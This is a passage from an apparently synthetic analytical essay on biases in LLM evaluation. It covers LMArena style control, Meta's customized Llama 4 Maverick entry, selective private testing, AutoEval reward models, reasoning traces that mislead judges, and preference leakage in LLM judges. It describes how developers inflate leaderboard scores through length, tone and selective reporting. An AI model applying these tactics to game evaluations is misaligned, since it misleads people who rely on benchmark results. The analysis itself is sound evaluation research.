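In the raw votes, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78%. These figures probably overstate the effect of tone, because they aren't adjusted for length or for which models write cheerfully. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones 54% of the time and negative ones 65%. Chen, Chiang and colleagues attribute this to people who ask for abuse, with prompts such as "Roast me". A harsh tone is part of answering such a prompt well, so a correction that subtracted its effect would penalize the model for following instructions.

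### The Llama 4 Maverick episode

When Chen, Chiang and colleagues controlled for style and tone together, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell, while Claude 3.7 rose. Visitors had already questioned the Llama 4 results. On 8 April 2025 Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, reproduced a statement from LMArena, as the site was then called. LMArena said that the model listed as "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental" was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer. It also said that Meta's interpretation of the site's policy "did not match what we expect from model providers".

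LMArena publicly released more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons. It also promised to add the version of Maverick that can be downloaded from Hugging Face and to tighten its rules. Anyone who used the experimental model's score to judge the downloadable one was relying on votes for a different model.

Style control could lower the experimental model's rank, but it couldn't reveal this substitution. It also couldn't remove all the gains from customization, because a developer who trains a model to win votes rewards whatever voters like, including habits that the regression doesn't measure.

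By September 2025, the site's rules allowed only models that the public could use through open weights, a paid interface or a consumer service. However, the *LMArena Leaderboard Policy* (2025) lets a provider choose the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message. A provider can therefore influence the length and tone of its model's answers without retraining, as a one-sentence instruction did in the AlpacaEval experiments.

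### The present default

In early 2025, style control was still secondary. A copy of the leaderboard on Hugging Face from that period lists the plain rank in the first column and the style-controlled rank in the second. Grok-3 ranked first without style control and third with it. By August 2025, style control had apparently become the default for the chat leaderboard. Arena announced in its *Leaderboard Changelog* that the search leaderboard would default to the ordinary Bradley-Terry model because style has different effects there than in ordinary chat. Arena would have had little reason to announce this if the chat leaderboard had the same default.

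The same seems to hold for text in 2026. In the Hugging Face thread *Text style control is out of sync*, andreferretti pointed out that a model in the site's top ten was missing from the published data, and Arena's staff added it. Arena's *Leaderboard Dataset* includes rankings with and without style control for text, user-uploaded images, search and documents. Other arenas have adopted the idea, including the one described in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025).

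The default features are probably still the original four. LMArena (2025) released 140,000 conversations from its text arena in July 2025, and the release notes listed token and Markdown counts as the data for style control but didn't mention emoji or tone. Chen, Chiang and colleagues had planned to extend sentiment control to every category, but the release does not show that it became part of the default.

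In May 2026, Arena added terms to its regression for two effects unrelated to style. It had begun turning a tenth of its one-to-one chats into comparisons between two randomly chosen models. It found that voters in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left, and that models had an advantage if they came from the same organization as the model that had written the earlier turns.

The second bias shows that kinship can affect human votes too, though the kinship is between the model and earlier answers in the conversation rather than between the model and the voter. LMArena had noticed something similar in its 2025 data. Gemini models did worse in later rounds of a conversation, but the decline was smaller when another Gemini model had written the preceding answer. A model may be better at continuing text that resembles its own.

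### How the correction can be too large or too small

LMSYS describes its analysis as observational and notes that a step-by-step explanation, for example, can make an answer to a reasoning question both longer and better. The length coefficient could then absorb the effect of this useful content.

Suppose that voters' preference for length itself adds 0.10 to the log-odds of winning per standard deviation of length, and that the useful content that usually comes with the extra length adds another 0.14. The regression then finds a length coefficient of 0.24, close to Arena's. Now take two models of equal overall quality, one of which always writes one standard deviation more than the other. The wordier model wins 52% of the raw votes because of the 0.10. Style control subtracts 0.24 from its log-odds and predicts that it would win only 47% at equal length, which penalizes the model unfairly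 by more than voters' preference for length had favored it.

A coefficient of 0.24 could also arise if voters' preference for length contributed 0.38 but models tended to ramble on questions they answered badly, which lowered the coefficient by 0.14. The wordier of two equally good models would then win 59% of the raw votes and still win 53% after the correction. These figures are invented, but the fitted coefficient would be the same in both situations. Telling them apart would require varying length without varying quality. LMSYS said it hoped to run randomized trials of this kind.

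If strong models wrote longer answers than weak ones on every prompt, a regression on style alone would attribute the strong models' wins to length. Arena's style control avoids this mistake because its regression also estimates each model's strength, and those estimates absorb the part of the length difference that stays constant across prompts.

A regression that ignores differences in model strength can greatly overstate the effect of length on votes. In a personal blog post, Liu (2026) used the 140,000 released conversations to predict votes from 11 features of the text, without terms for the models. The coefficient for word count fell from 0.58 to 0.14 when he included only pairs of models whose overall win rates were within five percentage points of each other. Much of the apparent benefit of length therefore seems to come from strong models writing more than weak ones.

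Liu also found that style still helped somewhat to predict the winner when models were closely matched. He measured how often the prediction ranked a randomly chosen win above a randomly chosen loss, where 50% is chance. Style features alone reached 58.5% for closely matched models, compared with 53% for the models' identities. His conclusion that formatting decides the winner among top models is too strong, because 58.5% leaves most of the outcome unpredicted. Two models with similar overall win rates can also give answers of very different quality to a particular question, so a longer or better-organized answer may have won because it was better.

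The effect of any feature outside the regression stays in the model's score. Voters may respond to a confident manner, a display of reasoning, a polished opening or praise for the question, none of which changes the token count much. The regression could include more features, and LMSYS mentions words associated with refusing a request and features that another model extracts automatically. Adding features leaves less style in the score but increases the risk of removing quality too. Controlling for the number of worked examples, for instance, could remove credit for helpful examples as well as decorative ones.

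### What a single coefficient hides

Each style coefficient is an average over many prompts and voters. Suppose lists add 0.2 to the log-odds of winning on technical questions and subtract 0.2 on requests for fiction. With equal numbers of each, the average effect is roughly zero, so the correction changes almost nothing. If lists don't affect the quality of either kind of response, a model that uses them everywhere keeps an undeserved advantage on technical questions and an undeserved penalty on fiction. The small Markdown coefficients in Arena's data could mean that voters are indifferent to Markdown or that opposing preferences cancel out.

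Arena's decision about search is direct evidence that style effects vary with the task. If Arena had applied the coefficients from ordinary chat to search, it would have corrected for preferences that search voters didn't have. LMArena's 2025 data release reports that the style coefficients were fairly stable between April and July 2025, so the average was steady over that period, but preferences may still have differed between users.

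The formula also assumes that length has a steady effect in one direction. Many readers would prefer a full answer to a one-line reply but tire of an essay, and a single coefficient can't represent a preference that rises and then falls. If the coefficient is positive, the regression will treat an extremely long answer as having benefited from its length, and style control will penalize it even though voters may already have marked it down for being too long.

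The text arena mixes creative prompts with mathematics, coding and ordinary questions, and the mix changes over time. In LMArena's 2025 data, coding and hard prompts had become more common and creative writing less common. An improvement in the overall score, with or without style control, could therefore come entirely from the technical prompts. A claim about better writing needs evidence from votes on writing prompts, with a style correction fitted to those votes.

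### The case for correcting anyway

An imperfect correction is still useful if readers can compare it with the uncorrected result, as they can with AlpacaEval's raw and length-controlled win rates. If a model gains about as much on both rankings, length and Markdown are unlikely to explain the gain. A gain on only one ranking is a reason to read the answers.

Style control also weakens the incentive to pad answers. On an uncorrected leaderboard, a developer can gain votes by making a model write more, which gives competitors a reason to do the same. Including length in the regression makes padding raise a score much less. Padding still helps to the extent that the correction is too small, and developers may instead exploit features the regression leaves out. But padding is among the most important strategies to discourage because it is among the easiest.

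The risk of penalizing thorough models is a good reason to publish both rankings, as Arena does, but not to abandon the correction.

### Private tests and fragile first places

Some weaknesses of the votes are unrelated to how an answer looks. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by researchers from Cohere Labs, Princeton, Stanford and other institutions, reports that providers tested undisclosed variants on Arena and published scores selectively. It also finds that proprietary developers had more access to the site's data than open-source ones, which let them fit their models to the arena, and that many models disappeared from the leaderboard without their providers being told.

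Selective reporting can inflate a score even when nobody changes a model's style. Suppose a developer tests ten equally good variants, and random error gives each rating a standard deviation of 10 points. On average, the highest of the ten ratings will be about 15 points above the variants' true level. If the developer reports only that rating, readers will see an improvement that is due to chance.

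The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* reports that Arena's operators rejected the accusation that they favoured large providers. Arena still defends private testing, arguing in its FAQ that companies already test many variants internally and that testing them on the site lets the public influence which ones proceed. Its September 2025 policy explicitly allows several variants per provider and states that Arena shares conversations from these tests to help providers improve their models.

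Since that month, Arena has also labelled the score of a model it tested before release as "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. New votes largely remove the effect of luck, because the developer didn't use them to choose the variant, but they don't remove a stylistic advantage. If the winning variant did well because people liked its style, people will still like that style after release, and the final score will still include the effect of any part of it that the regression doesn't measure.

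The order at the top can also depend on very few votes. Researchers at MIT and IBM Research looked for the votes whose removal would most easily change the leader, and according to The Decoder, removing 2 of 57,477 was enough to replace one version of GPT-4 with another. The leading model had lost both votes to much weaker models, one to Vicuna-13B in 43rd place and one to a StripedHyena model in 45th. Such a loss lowers a model's score almost twice as much as a loss to an equal, because the Bradley-Terry model predicts a near-certain win for the stronger model but only an even chance between equals.

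The researchers chose those two votes for their influence. Removing two at random would almost certainly not have changed the leader. The result mainly shows that the two GPT-4 versions were nearly tied, so there was little basis for calling either one the best. Other rankings were somewhat more robust. Changing the leader required removing 28 of 29,845 votes in the vision arena and 61 of 24,469 in the search arena. On MT-Bench, which uses 80 carefully written questions and expert annotators, it required removing 92 of 3,355, or 2.74%. When a developer claims an improvement, the size of the lead and its margin of error matter much more than first place.

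### Predicting votes with AutoEval

In 2026 Arena began publishing scores for some models before people had voted on them. Its system, AutoEval, uses a reward model trained on millions of past votes. Arena takes real prompts and answers from the site and has the new model answer the same prompts. The reward model scores each answer separately, and the difference between the two scores gives a probability that a voter would prefer the new model's answer. Arena combines these artificial votes with human votes on other models and calculates the ranking as usual. This takes less than an hour, and Arena labels the score "AutoEval" until enough human votes arrive.

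Arena trained a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and tested it on models released later. It reports a rank correlation above 0.98 between predicted and actual scores. It also reports that, in head-to-head comparisons among more than 40 models, AutoEval picked the right winner over 90% of the time when the true gap exceeded 10 points, and every time when it exceeded 15. Arena says its text reward model predicts human preferences 8–10% more accurately than frontier language-model judges such as GPT-5.

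This is evidence that AutoEval predicts votes well, including votes cast for reasons other than quality. A reward model trained on votes from people who like length and a cheerful tone can be expected to reward both. If the 41-point conversion is right, making answers one standard deviation longer adds about four times the 10-point gap that AutoEval usually detects. Without style control, AutoEval is therefore precise enough to show a change in verbosity as a clear improvement. With style control, the regression can adjust the artificial votes for length and Markdown, but separating these from useful content is as hard as before, and the effects of unlisted features remain in the score.

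A reward model can also add its own errors. Thousands of other voters dilute the effect of one voter's odd preference, but AutoEval uses the same reward model to generate every artificial vote on the new model. If that reward model overrates a certain kind of opening, more votes won't dilute the error. Arena acknowledges that voters' preferences and the models themselves keep changing, so a new training method that gives answers an unfamiliar style could cause errors that the test on earlier releases didn't reveal.

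Arena suggests using AutoEval to narrow a large pool of candidate models before a full evaluation. The candidates that survive this step will tend to be those that best fit the reward model, including its mistakes. Later human votes should expose preferences found only in the reward model, but not those it learned from voters, because the new voters are likely to share them.

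## Do judges favour models that reason, whether or not readers do?

Reasoning can affect a language-model judge's verdict in three ways. If the evaluator shows the judge the answering model's reasoning trace, the trace may make a poor answer more convincing. Even if the evaluator hides the trace, training the model to reason may have changed its prose in ways the judge favours. And if the judge itself reasons before giving a verdict, superficial features may sway it less.

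### When the judge can read the trace

In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) asked ten language-model judges whether short answers were correct. Each judge assessed the answers twice, once with only the question and answer and once with the reasoning trace of the model that wrote the answer as well. They used 500 questions from each of four sets, two factual and two mathematical. Judges replied "certain" to mark an answer as definitely correct and "uncertain" otherwise. Tu and colleagues classed GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 as strong judges and seven smaller open models as weak ones.

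The table gives percentages, calculated from the paper's results, of wrong answers that four of the judges accepted on Natural Questions, one of the factual sets. Either Qwen3-8B, a small model, or DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the answers.

| Judge | Qwen3-8B's errors, no trace | Qwen3-8B's errors, with trace | DeepSeek's errors, no trace | DeepSeek's errors, with trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 86 | 23 | 91 |
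| GPT-4o | 30 | 29 | 17 | 87 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45 | 23 | 18 | 94 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 | 8 | 12 | 63 |

All seven weak judges accepted more of Qwen3-8B's errors when they could read its reasoning trace. Claude and DeepSeek used the same traces to catch errors they had missed without them. But DeepSeek's traces misled every judge Tu and colleagues tested them on, including Claude. The researchers suspect that these traces look plausible and well structured even when the answer is wrong. If so, strong judges can mainly resist being misled by traces from weaker models, although results from one strong model are weak evidence for a general rule.

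Claude also became stricter with correct answers. It rejected 9% of Qwen3-8B's correct answers without the trace and 44% with it. Its overall accuracy still rose, from 75.8% to 84.0%, because 77% of the answers were wrong, which favours a stricter judge. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems where 94% of the answers were right, the trace made Qwen3-8B more lenient as a judge. It accepted 99% of answers instead of 74%, and its accuracy rose from 75.2% to 94.6%. On a harder mathematics set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the trace again made it accept more (92% instead of 71%), but its accuracy fell from 68% to 58%. A judge that accepts too many answers can therefore look accurate on a test made up mostly of correct ones.

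A judge's acceptance rate barely changed whether or not the context showed that the answers were its own. Qwen3-8B accepted 61.4% of its answers when it judged them straight after producing them, and 61.7% when it assessed its answers and traces as a separate judge.

Tu and colleagues then edited the traces to separate fluency from factual accuracy. They disrupted fluency by inserting a few true but irrelevant statements, for example that the Earth orbits the Sun once every 365 days. They added errors by making some of these statements false, for example by changing 365 days to 100. They left the answers unchanged, and 44.8% of them were correct.

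Adding true but irrelevant statements to the start of the trace cut the share of answers the judges accepted from 91.0% to 61.0% for Qwen3-8B, from 48.6% to 18.4% for GPT-4o and from 24.4% to 1.0% for DeepSeek-V3.1. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 must have rejected many correct answers because of these statements. Putting the same statements at the end of the trace lowered GPT-4o's share less, to 39.2%.

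False statements had a smaller and less regular effect. Making one statement false lowered GPT-4o's figure from 18.4% to 13.4%, but with more false statements it ranged from 7.8% to 23.4%. Qwen3-8B's figure fell steadily at first and ended at 47.6%. "Fluency" is a slightly misleading name for what the experiment changed, because the inserted sentences each read smoothly but make the trace incoherent. Most of the judges treated an incoherent trace as a sign of a wrong answer.

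All these tasks have right answers, so applying the results to writing is an inference. A reasoning trace may explain what a story is meant to convey, and a judge could then give credit for a theme that no reader would notice on the page. An evaluator can avoid that risk by deleting the trace before the judge sees the response, but this doesn't undo changes that training has made to the prose.

### Sixty pairs of stories

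*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), a study by researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, and other institutions, compared short stories without their reasoning traces. The models wrote stories of about 500 words from 20 premises taken from two writing sites. The researchers paired DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, which was built on the same base model but without R1's emphasis on reasoning. They also paired GPT-5 with the older GPT-4o, once with GPT-5 choosing how long to reason and once with it set to high reasoning effort. Each of the three comparisons had 20 pairs.

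Seven undergraduates from English and psychology departments read all 60 pairs without knowing which model had written each story. For each pair, they chose the stronger story on each of five qualities (authenticity, empathy, engagement, power to provoke emotion and narrative complexity) and then the one they preferred overall. They could not call a tie.

The judge was an ensemble of five set-ups built on two Llama models and one Qwen model. Each set-up scored every story from 1 to 5 on one of the five qualities, and the story with the higher average counted as the judge's choice. For each quality, the researchers chose the set-up that best matched human ratings of older stories. The ensemble's rank correlation with those ratings was 0.644, higher than any single set-up's. The researchers say this figure is probably optimistic, because they chose and tested the set-ups on the same ratings.

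| Comparison | Readers' votes for the reasoning model | 95% interval | Pairs in which the judge chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 against V3 | 42.9% | 27.4–57.5% | 95.0% |
| GPT-5 (automatic) against GPT-4o | 60.0% | 43.4–77.5% | 100% |
| GPT-5 (high) against GPT-4o | 62.9% | 45.7–80.8% | 100% |
| All pairs | 55.2% | – | 98.3% |

The contrast between 98.3% and 55.2% somewhat exaggerates the disagreement, because the judge's figure is a share of pairs and the readers' figure is a share of votes. If 60% of readers preferred GPT-5's story in each pair, a judge that perfectly predicted the majority would choose GPT-5 100% of the time. The study's results are compatible with this, since its statistical model showed no variation between GPT pairs in how strongly readers preferred one story overall. Readers also gave GPT-5 fairly clear wins on some qualities. With automatic reasoning, its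 stories won 70.7% of votes for provoking emotion, and at both settings they won about 69% for empathy.

The judge's verdicts on the DeepSeek pairs are much harder to reconcile with the readers' votes. The judge chose R1 in 19 of 20 pairs but agreed with the majority of readers in only 30% of them. In one pair, all seven readers preferred V3's story. One praised its imagery and dialogue and complained that R1's "takes too long to reach the prompt". The judge still scored R1's story higher, even on engagement, where R1 received no votes. The interval for the readers' votes includes 50%, so V3 may not be the better storyteller. But if the readers had no real preference, an unbiased judge would have no reason to choose R1 almost every time.

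Readers gave R1 61.4% of votes for provoking emotion, its one strength with them, but only 39.3% for engagement. A developer who asked readers only about emotion could therefore report a gain from reasoning that would not appear if they asked which story readers preferred.

### How much the readers agreed

Two readers chose the same story overall in 51.9% of cases, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, averaged 0.070 across the six questions and was highest for empathy, at 0.186. One reader preferred the reasoning model in 80% of pairs and another in 36.7%. This much disagreement limits how closely any judge could match the readers.

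The researchers attribute the disagreement to taste rather than carelessness. For six of the seven readers, the overall choice closely followed their verdict on at least one of the five qualities. That rules out random clicking, but a reader who picked a favourite almost arbitrarily and then filled in the other answers to match would look just as consistent. The researchers also cite three pairs on which all seven readers agreed. Seven people tossing coins would agree on about one pair in 60, so three such pairs are weak evidence.

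The statistical model supports their explanation better. In 12 of its 18 combinations of comparison and question, votes varied more between readers than between pairs of stories. Some readers consistently leaned towards the reasoning models and others against them. With only seven readers, the average depends heavily on which ones the researchers recruited, and the wide intervals in the table reflect this.

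### What the judge may have been rewarding

Sentence length had the clearest link to preferences of any surface feature measured. GPT-5's sentences were on average 6.5 words shorter than those in the paired GPT-4o stories. Across all 60 pairs, the shorter the reasoning model's sentences were relative to the other model's, the more readers preferred it (a correlation of −0.59). The judge's scores followed the same pattern, especially for engagement, where the correlation with sentence length was −0.70.

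Sentence length can't explain the DeepSeek verdicts, because R1 and V3 wrote sentences of almost identical length. But R1's stories were longer in every pair, by 95 words on average. Both DeepSeek models, unlike the GPT models, were told to write as long a story as possible. Both Soumik and Hou et al. found that Llama 3.3 70B, one of the models in this ensemble, favours longer answers.

Length remains a plausible cause of the judge's preference for R1, even though the study found that longer stories received lower scores from the judge. That result pools the two model families. GPT-5 wrote shorter stories than GPT-4o and won by a wide margin in the judge's scores, which could produce the negative correlation even if R1's extra length raised its scores. The researchers make the same point about the readers' preferences, and found no significant effect of length on them within either family.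 They don't report a similar breakdown for the judge.

Familiarity is a less likely cause. The researchers measured how predictable each story was to Llama 3.1 70B, which supplied three of the five set-ups. The reasoning model's story was less predictable in all 60 pairs, so a judge that favoured familiar text would have chosen the other story. The judge might instead reward unusual wording, but because the reasoning model's story was less predictable in every pair, that effect can't be separated from the effect of any other consistent difference between the models' stories.

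All five set-ups favoured the reasoning models, choosing them in 87.4% to 98.8% of the comparisons that did not end in a tie. Three of the set-ups share a model, so the five results are not independent. The 60 pairs also involve only two model families, so the judges may favour something about how GPT-5 and R1 write that other reasoning models don't share.

The study can't show that reasoning training caused the judge's preference, because R1 and V3 also differ in training data and style, and GPT-5 and GPT-4o differ in ways that OpenAI has not disclosed. The researchers kept one story per model and premise, and their sample could reliably detect only preferences of about 13 percentage points or more within a comparison, even before allowing for differences between readers. They also tested only one method of judging, in which the ensemble scored each story separately. A judge that compared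 the stories side by side might behave differently.

### Human votes with thinking switched on and off

Some models allow a cleaner comparison because users can switch extended thinking on or off without changing the weights. Scale AI's SEAL Showdown uses human votes to rank several of these models both with and without thinking. Users chat with a model of their choice on Scale's platform, which occasionally offers a second, anonymous response from another model. They can prefer either response or call both good or both bad, and the platform names the models only after the vote.

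Showdown fits a Bradley-Terry model with controls for length, Markdown, loading time and whether a model was already part of the conversation. These controls matter because voters respond strongly to presentation. A response 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won 20% of comparisons, while one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Voters also favoured responses that took longer to load. Scale suggests that people may take a long wait as a sign of careful thought, but warns that a variable missing from its regression could explain the pattern.

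The September 2025 leaderboard included three Claude models with and without thinking. The table gives their adjusted scores and confidence intervals.

| Model | Without thinking | With thinking | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1093.6 (1086.7–1102.6) | 1067.2 (1057.5–1075.1) | 26.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1065.8 (1058.3–1071.7) | 1039.3 (1032.3–1045.6) | 26.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1075.0 (1070.3–1081.4) | 1032.9 (1027.3–1038.3) | 42.1 |

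The version without thinking leads in all three pairs, and the intervals within each pair don't overlap, but the leads are small. If Showdown uses the chess scale, a 26-point lead means winning about 54% of comparisons and a 42-point lead about 56%. If it multiplies the strengths by 400 instead, the figures are about 52% and 53%.

Much of the difference between the thinking and non-thinking versions appears only after the adjustment. In the unadjusted ranking, both versions of Opus 4.1 were second and both versions of Opus 4 were sixth, while Sonnet 4 was fifth without thinking and seventh with it. Scale attributes the gap after adjustment to the thinking versions' slower responses. But controlling for length alone also separated the pairs, moving Opus 4 to third without thinking and eighth with it, so the thinking versions probably wrote longer responses too.

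Controlling for loading time may be unfair to models that think. A model is likely to think longest about hard prompts, where thinking also helps most. The regression could then attribute votes earned by the better answer to the longer wait, and subtract them from the thinking version's score. The adjusted scores are therefore weak evidence that thinking makes responses worse. Together with the near-ties in the unadjusted ranking, they are better evidence that thinking didn't make everyday responses much more appealing.

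Scale's direct comparisons between the thinking and non-thinking versions of each Claude model support this reading. The thinking versions did better on difficult prompts but had little advantage on easier ones, which were much more common. Only 12.4% of Showdown's prompts involved coding and 4.0% reasoning, so most votes came from tasks where extra thinking helps less.

Later rankings are mixed. On Scale AI's leaderboard in March 2026, the version without thinking ranked above the thinking version for Sonnet 4.5 (6th against 8th), Haiku 4.5 (15th against 17th), Opus 4.1 (12th against 14th) and Sonnet 4 (17th against 18th). For Opus 4.5, the thinking version ranked higher (2nd against 3rd). Differences of one or two places may mean little without the scores and their margins of error. In May 2026, a preview page from Scale Labs, the company's research site, showed the two versions of Opus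 4.7 less than a point apart, with about 5,000 to 6,000 votes each.

The gaps between OpenAI's models are much larger. In March 2026, GPT-5 Chat, which doesn't reason, ranked 8th out of 26 models, and the reasoning version of GPT-5 ranked 24th. GPT-5.2's chat version shared first place, while its reasoning version ranked 11th. When the reasoning version of GPT-5 joined the leaderboard in November 2025, a post for Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* called its low ranking surprising. But the chat and reasoning versions are separate models, rather than one model with reasoning turned on or off, so other differences in training could explain the gaps.

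Showdown's human voters show no general preference for a model that thinks before answering, so an evaluator can't assume that a judge's preference for such models reflects what people want. The votes cover ordinary conversation rather than fiction. They also can't show whether training for reasoning changes a model's prose, because the style of Claude's answers may reflect that training even when its thinking is turned off. Whether thinking raises scores on a writing benchmark depends on the benchmark's judge.

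### Judges that reason before the verdict

Tu and colleagues had their judges answer immediately, and most set-ups in the story study's ensemble also answered immediately. A judge that works through the comparison first might detect that a long answer repeats itself, or that a confident-sounding trace depends on a mistake.

Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, compared three small Qwen3 models as judges with thinking switched on and off. The judges chose between pairs of answers from RewardBench, a benchmark in which one answer in each pair is known to be better. Thinking raised the accuracy of the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, from 60.1% to 78.8% on difficult chat comparisons and from 77.1% to 96.1% on reasoning tasks, but only from 95.1% to 96.1% on ordinary chat. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, stayed below 50%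 on difficult chat either way, so thinking isn't enough when a judge is too weak for the task.

The researchers also added misleading cues and measured how often the 4-billion-parameter judge kept its verdict. When they told it that 90% of people preferred one of the answers, it kept its verdict 86.6% of the time without thinking and 91.8% with it. When they reversed the order of the answers, the figures were 83.4% and 91.3%. When they had another model lengthen the worse answer to test for verbosity bias, the figures were 73.9% and 83.5%.

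On average, thinking made this judge more consistent under every cue, but it didn't remove the bias towards length. With thinking on, its consistency on difficult chat was only 71.9% after the researchers lengthened the worse answer. When they attached a name such as "ChatGPT" or "Human Expert" to an answer, the judge did slightly worse on difficult chat with thinking (83.7%) than without (85.7%).

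Consistency also differs from accuracy, since a judge that already preferred the worse answer would count as consistent if it kept preferring it. The verbosity test used only items with verifiable answers, where a judge can work out which answer is right and stick to it. A judge can't do this when comparing two competent short stories, because there is no right answer to work out.

The story study contains a small test of reasoning judges on fiction. Two of its set-ups both used Llama 3.1 70B with the same number of example ratings, but only one reasoned step by step before scoring. Across the five qualities and 60 pairs, the judge without step-by-step reasoning favoured the reasoning model's story 244 times and the other story 3 times, with 53 ties. With step-by-step reasoning, the counts were 195, 29 and 76.

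Reasoning first made the judge less one-sided, partly because it gave the two stories equal scores more often. When it chose between them, it still picked the reasoning model's story about 87% of the time, while readers gave those stories 58.0% of their votes on the same qualities. Reasoning first also didn't bring the judge closer to human ratings of the older stories. The average correlation was 0.561, against 0.578 for the set-up that scored them directly.

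## Do judges favour their own outputs and those of related models?

A judge can be related to the model it grades in four ways. They can be the same model. They can belong to the same family, like two sizes of Qwen, and so share much of their design and training data. One can be trained on the other's outputs, as when a developer trains a small model on GPT-4o's answers. Or they can behave alike, for instance by making the same mistakes, even though neither developer used the other's model. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Goel and colleagues (2025) that judges favour models that are functionally similar to them.

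Models' names usually show whether they belong to the same family. It is much harder to tell whether one model was trained on another's outputs, because developers rarely disclose their training data, and similar behaviour can be found only by measuring it.

### Recognition, familiarity and shared taste

Researchers have proposed three explanations for why a judge would favour a related model's outputs. One is that the judge identifies a text as its own and gives it a higher score. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, trace this idea to a 2024 study by Panickssery and colleagues, which found that models better at recognising their own outputs also favoured them more.

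Another explanation is familiarity. Wataoka and colleagues argued in 2024 that judges favour text with low perplexity, meaning text in which the judge can easily predict each successive word. A model's own writing tends to have low perplexity for it, but so does any similar writing, so familiarity would also explain a preference for the outputs of related models and for other text that resembles the judge's own.

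The remaining explanation is shared taste. If two models have learned that a good answer opens with a summary and ends with an offer of further help, each will write such answers and favour them when judging. This explanation overlaps with familiarity, because a model trained to write what it rates highly will also find that kind of text predictable. Recognition is easier to distinguish from the other two, because it implies that a judge that can't tell who wrote a text should show no bias.

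### Preference leakage

Li, Sun and colleagues (*Preference Leakage*, 2025) tested whether a judge favours models trained on its outputs. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3-70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, and used each set of answers to train separate copies of two smaller "student" models, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B. They started from versions of the students without instruction training, because that training might already have included another model's outputs. The models that had written the training data then judged the students in pairs on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

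Their preference leakage score measures how much more each judge favours its own student than the other judge does:

PLS(i, j) = ½ × [ (WR(i,i) − AVG(i,j)) / AVG(i,j) + (WR(j,j) − AVG(j,i)) / AVG(j,i) ]

AVG(i,j) = ½ × [ WR(i,i) + WR(i,j) ]

WR(i,j) is the win rate that judge j gives to judge i's student. Suppose, with invented numbers, that GPT-4o's student wins 60% of comparisons against Gemini's student when GPT-4o judges and 40% when Gemini does. The average is 50%, and 60% is 20% higher than that, so this half of the formula gives 20%. If there are no ties, Gemini's student wins 60% when Gemini judges and 40% when GPT-4o does, so the other half and the overall score are also 20%. For evenly matched students, the score is therefore the gap in percentage points between the two judges' win rates for the same student.

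Both judges evaluate the same answers, so a student that writes better should win with both, leaving the score near zero. However, the score can't show which judge is biased, because it would be positive even if only one of them were.

The score averaged 23.6% for Mistral students trained on data written by GPT-4o and Gemini. Li and colleagues then weakened the link between the judge and the model that wrote the training data.

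| Link between data writer and judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
| Writer trained on judge's outputs, same instructions | 17.8% | 20.7% | 19.3% |
| Writer trained on judge's outputs, new instructions | 18.3% | 26.3% | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 10.1% | 7.6% | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 3.3% | 2.2% | 2.8% |

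In the second and third rows, the researchers trained a Mistral model on the judge's outputs, had it write new training data, and trained a new student on that data. This student never saw the judge's own text, yet the judge favoured it almost as much. The result was similar whether the intermediate model answered the instructions it had been trained on (19.3%) or different ones (22.3%). In the "same series" row, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged students of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash. In the last row, the judges were the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro.

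The drop to 2.8% suggests that a shared brand name matters little when the models differ. But the older judges were also weaker, and random errors shrink the score whether or not a judge is biased.

The whole gradient also comes from one pair of data writers. For GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, the score was −0.1% with Mistral students and 1.7% with Qwen students. This may be because neither judge favoured its own student, or because the two judges have similar preferences, so that each favoured both students equally and the effects cancelled. The score can't distinguish these cases, so a low value doesn't prove that the judges are neutral.

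Recognition does not explain the leakage well. When Li and colleagues asked the judges to identify their students' answers, the judges did no better than guessing, with accuracy between 30% and 53%. The answers did carry traces of the students' teachers, since a small classifier trained to tell the three students' answers apart was right 82.4% of the time, against 33% by chance.

Some of those traces are stylistic. In a later test with Gemini 2.0 replacing Gemini 1.5 as a judge, the researchers had another model rewrite the students' answers to neutralise style, formatting or wording separately. For the GPT-4o and Gemini pair, the score fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when style was neutralised, 9.8% for formatting and 11.2% for wording. For Llama and Gemini, it fell less, from 18.8% to between 14.5% and 18.2%. Correcting for length and Markdown would therefore probably remove some leakage but leave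 much of it.

Leakage was lowest on mathematical questions and higher on writing and programming. It grew roughly in proportion to the share of training data that came from the judge, with no threshold below which it disappeared, so developers can't assume that a small amount of synthetic data won't matter.

### When the judge's own answer is better

A strong model should often prefer its own answers, because they are often better. To measure bias, researchers therefore need to estimate how often the judge's own answer was better.

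Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, obtained that estimate from three other models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. They call the combined verdicts "gold judgments". Their DBG score is the win rate that a judge gives its own answers minus the win rate in the gold judgments. If q is the quality difference on a prompt and b is the judge's bias towards itself, both in log-odds, then:

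DBG = average over prompts of [ σ(q + b) − σ(q) ]

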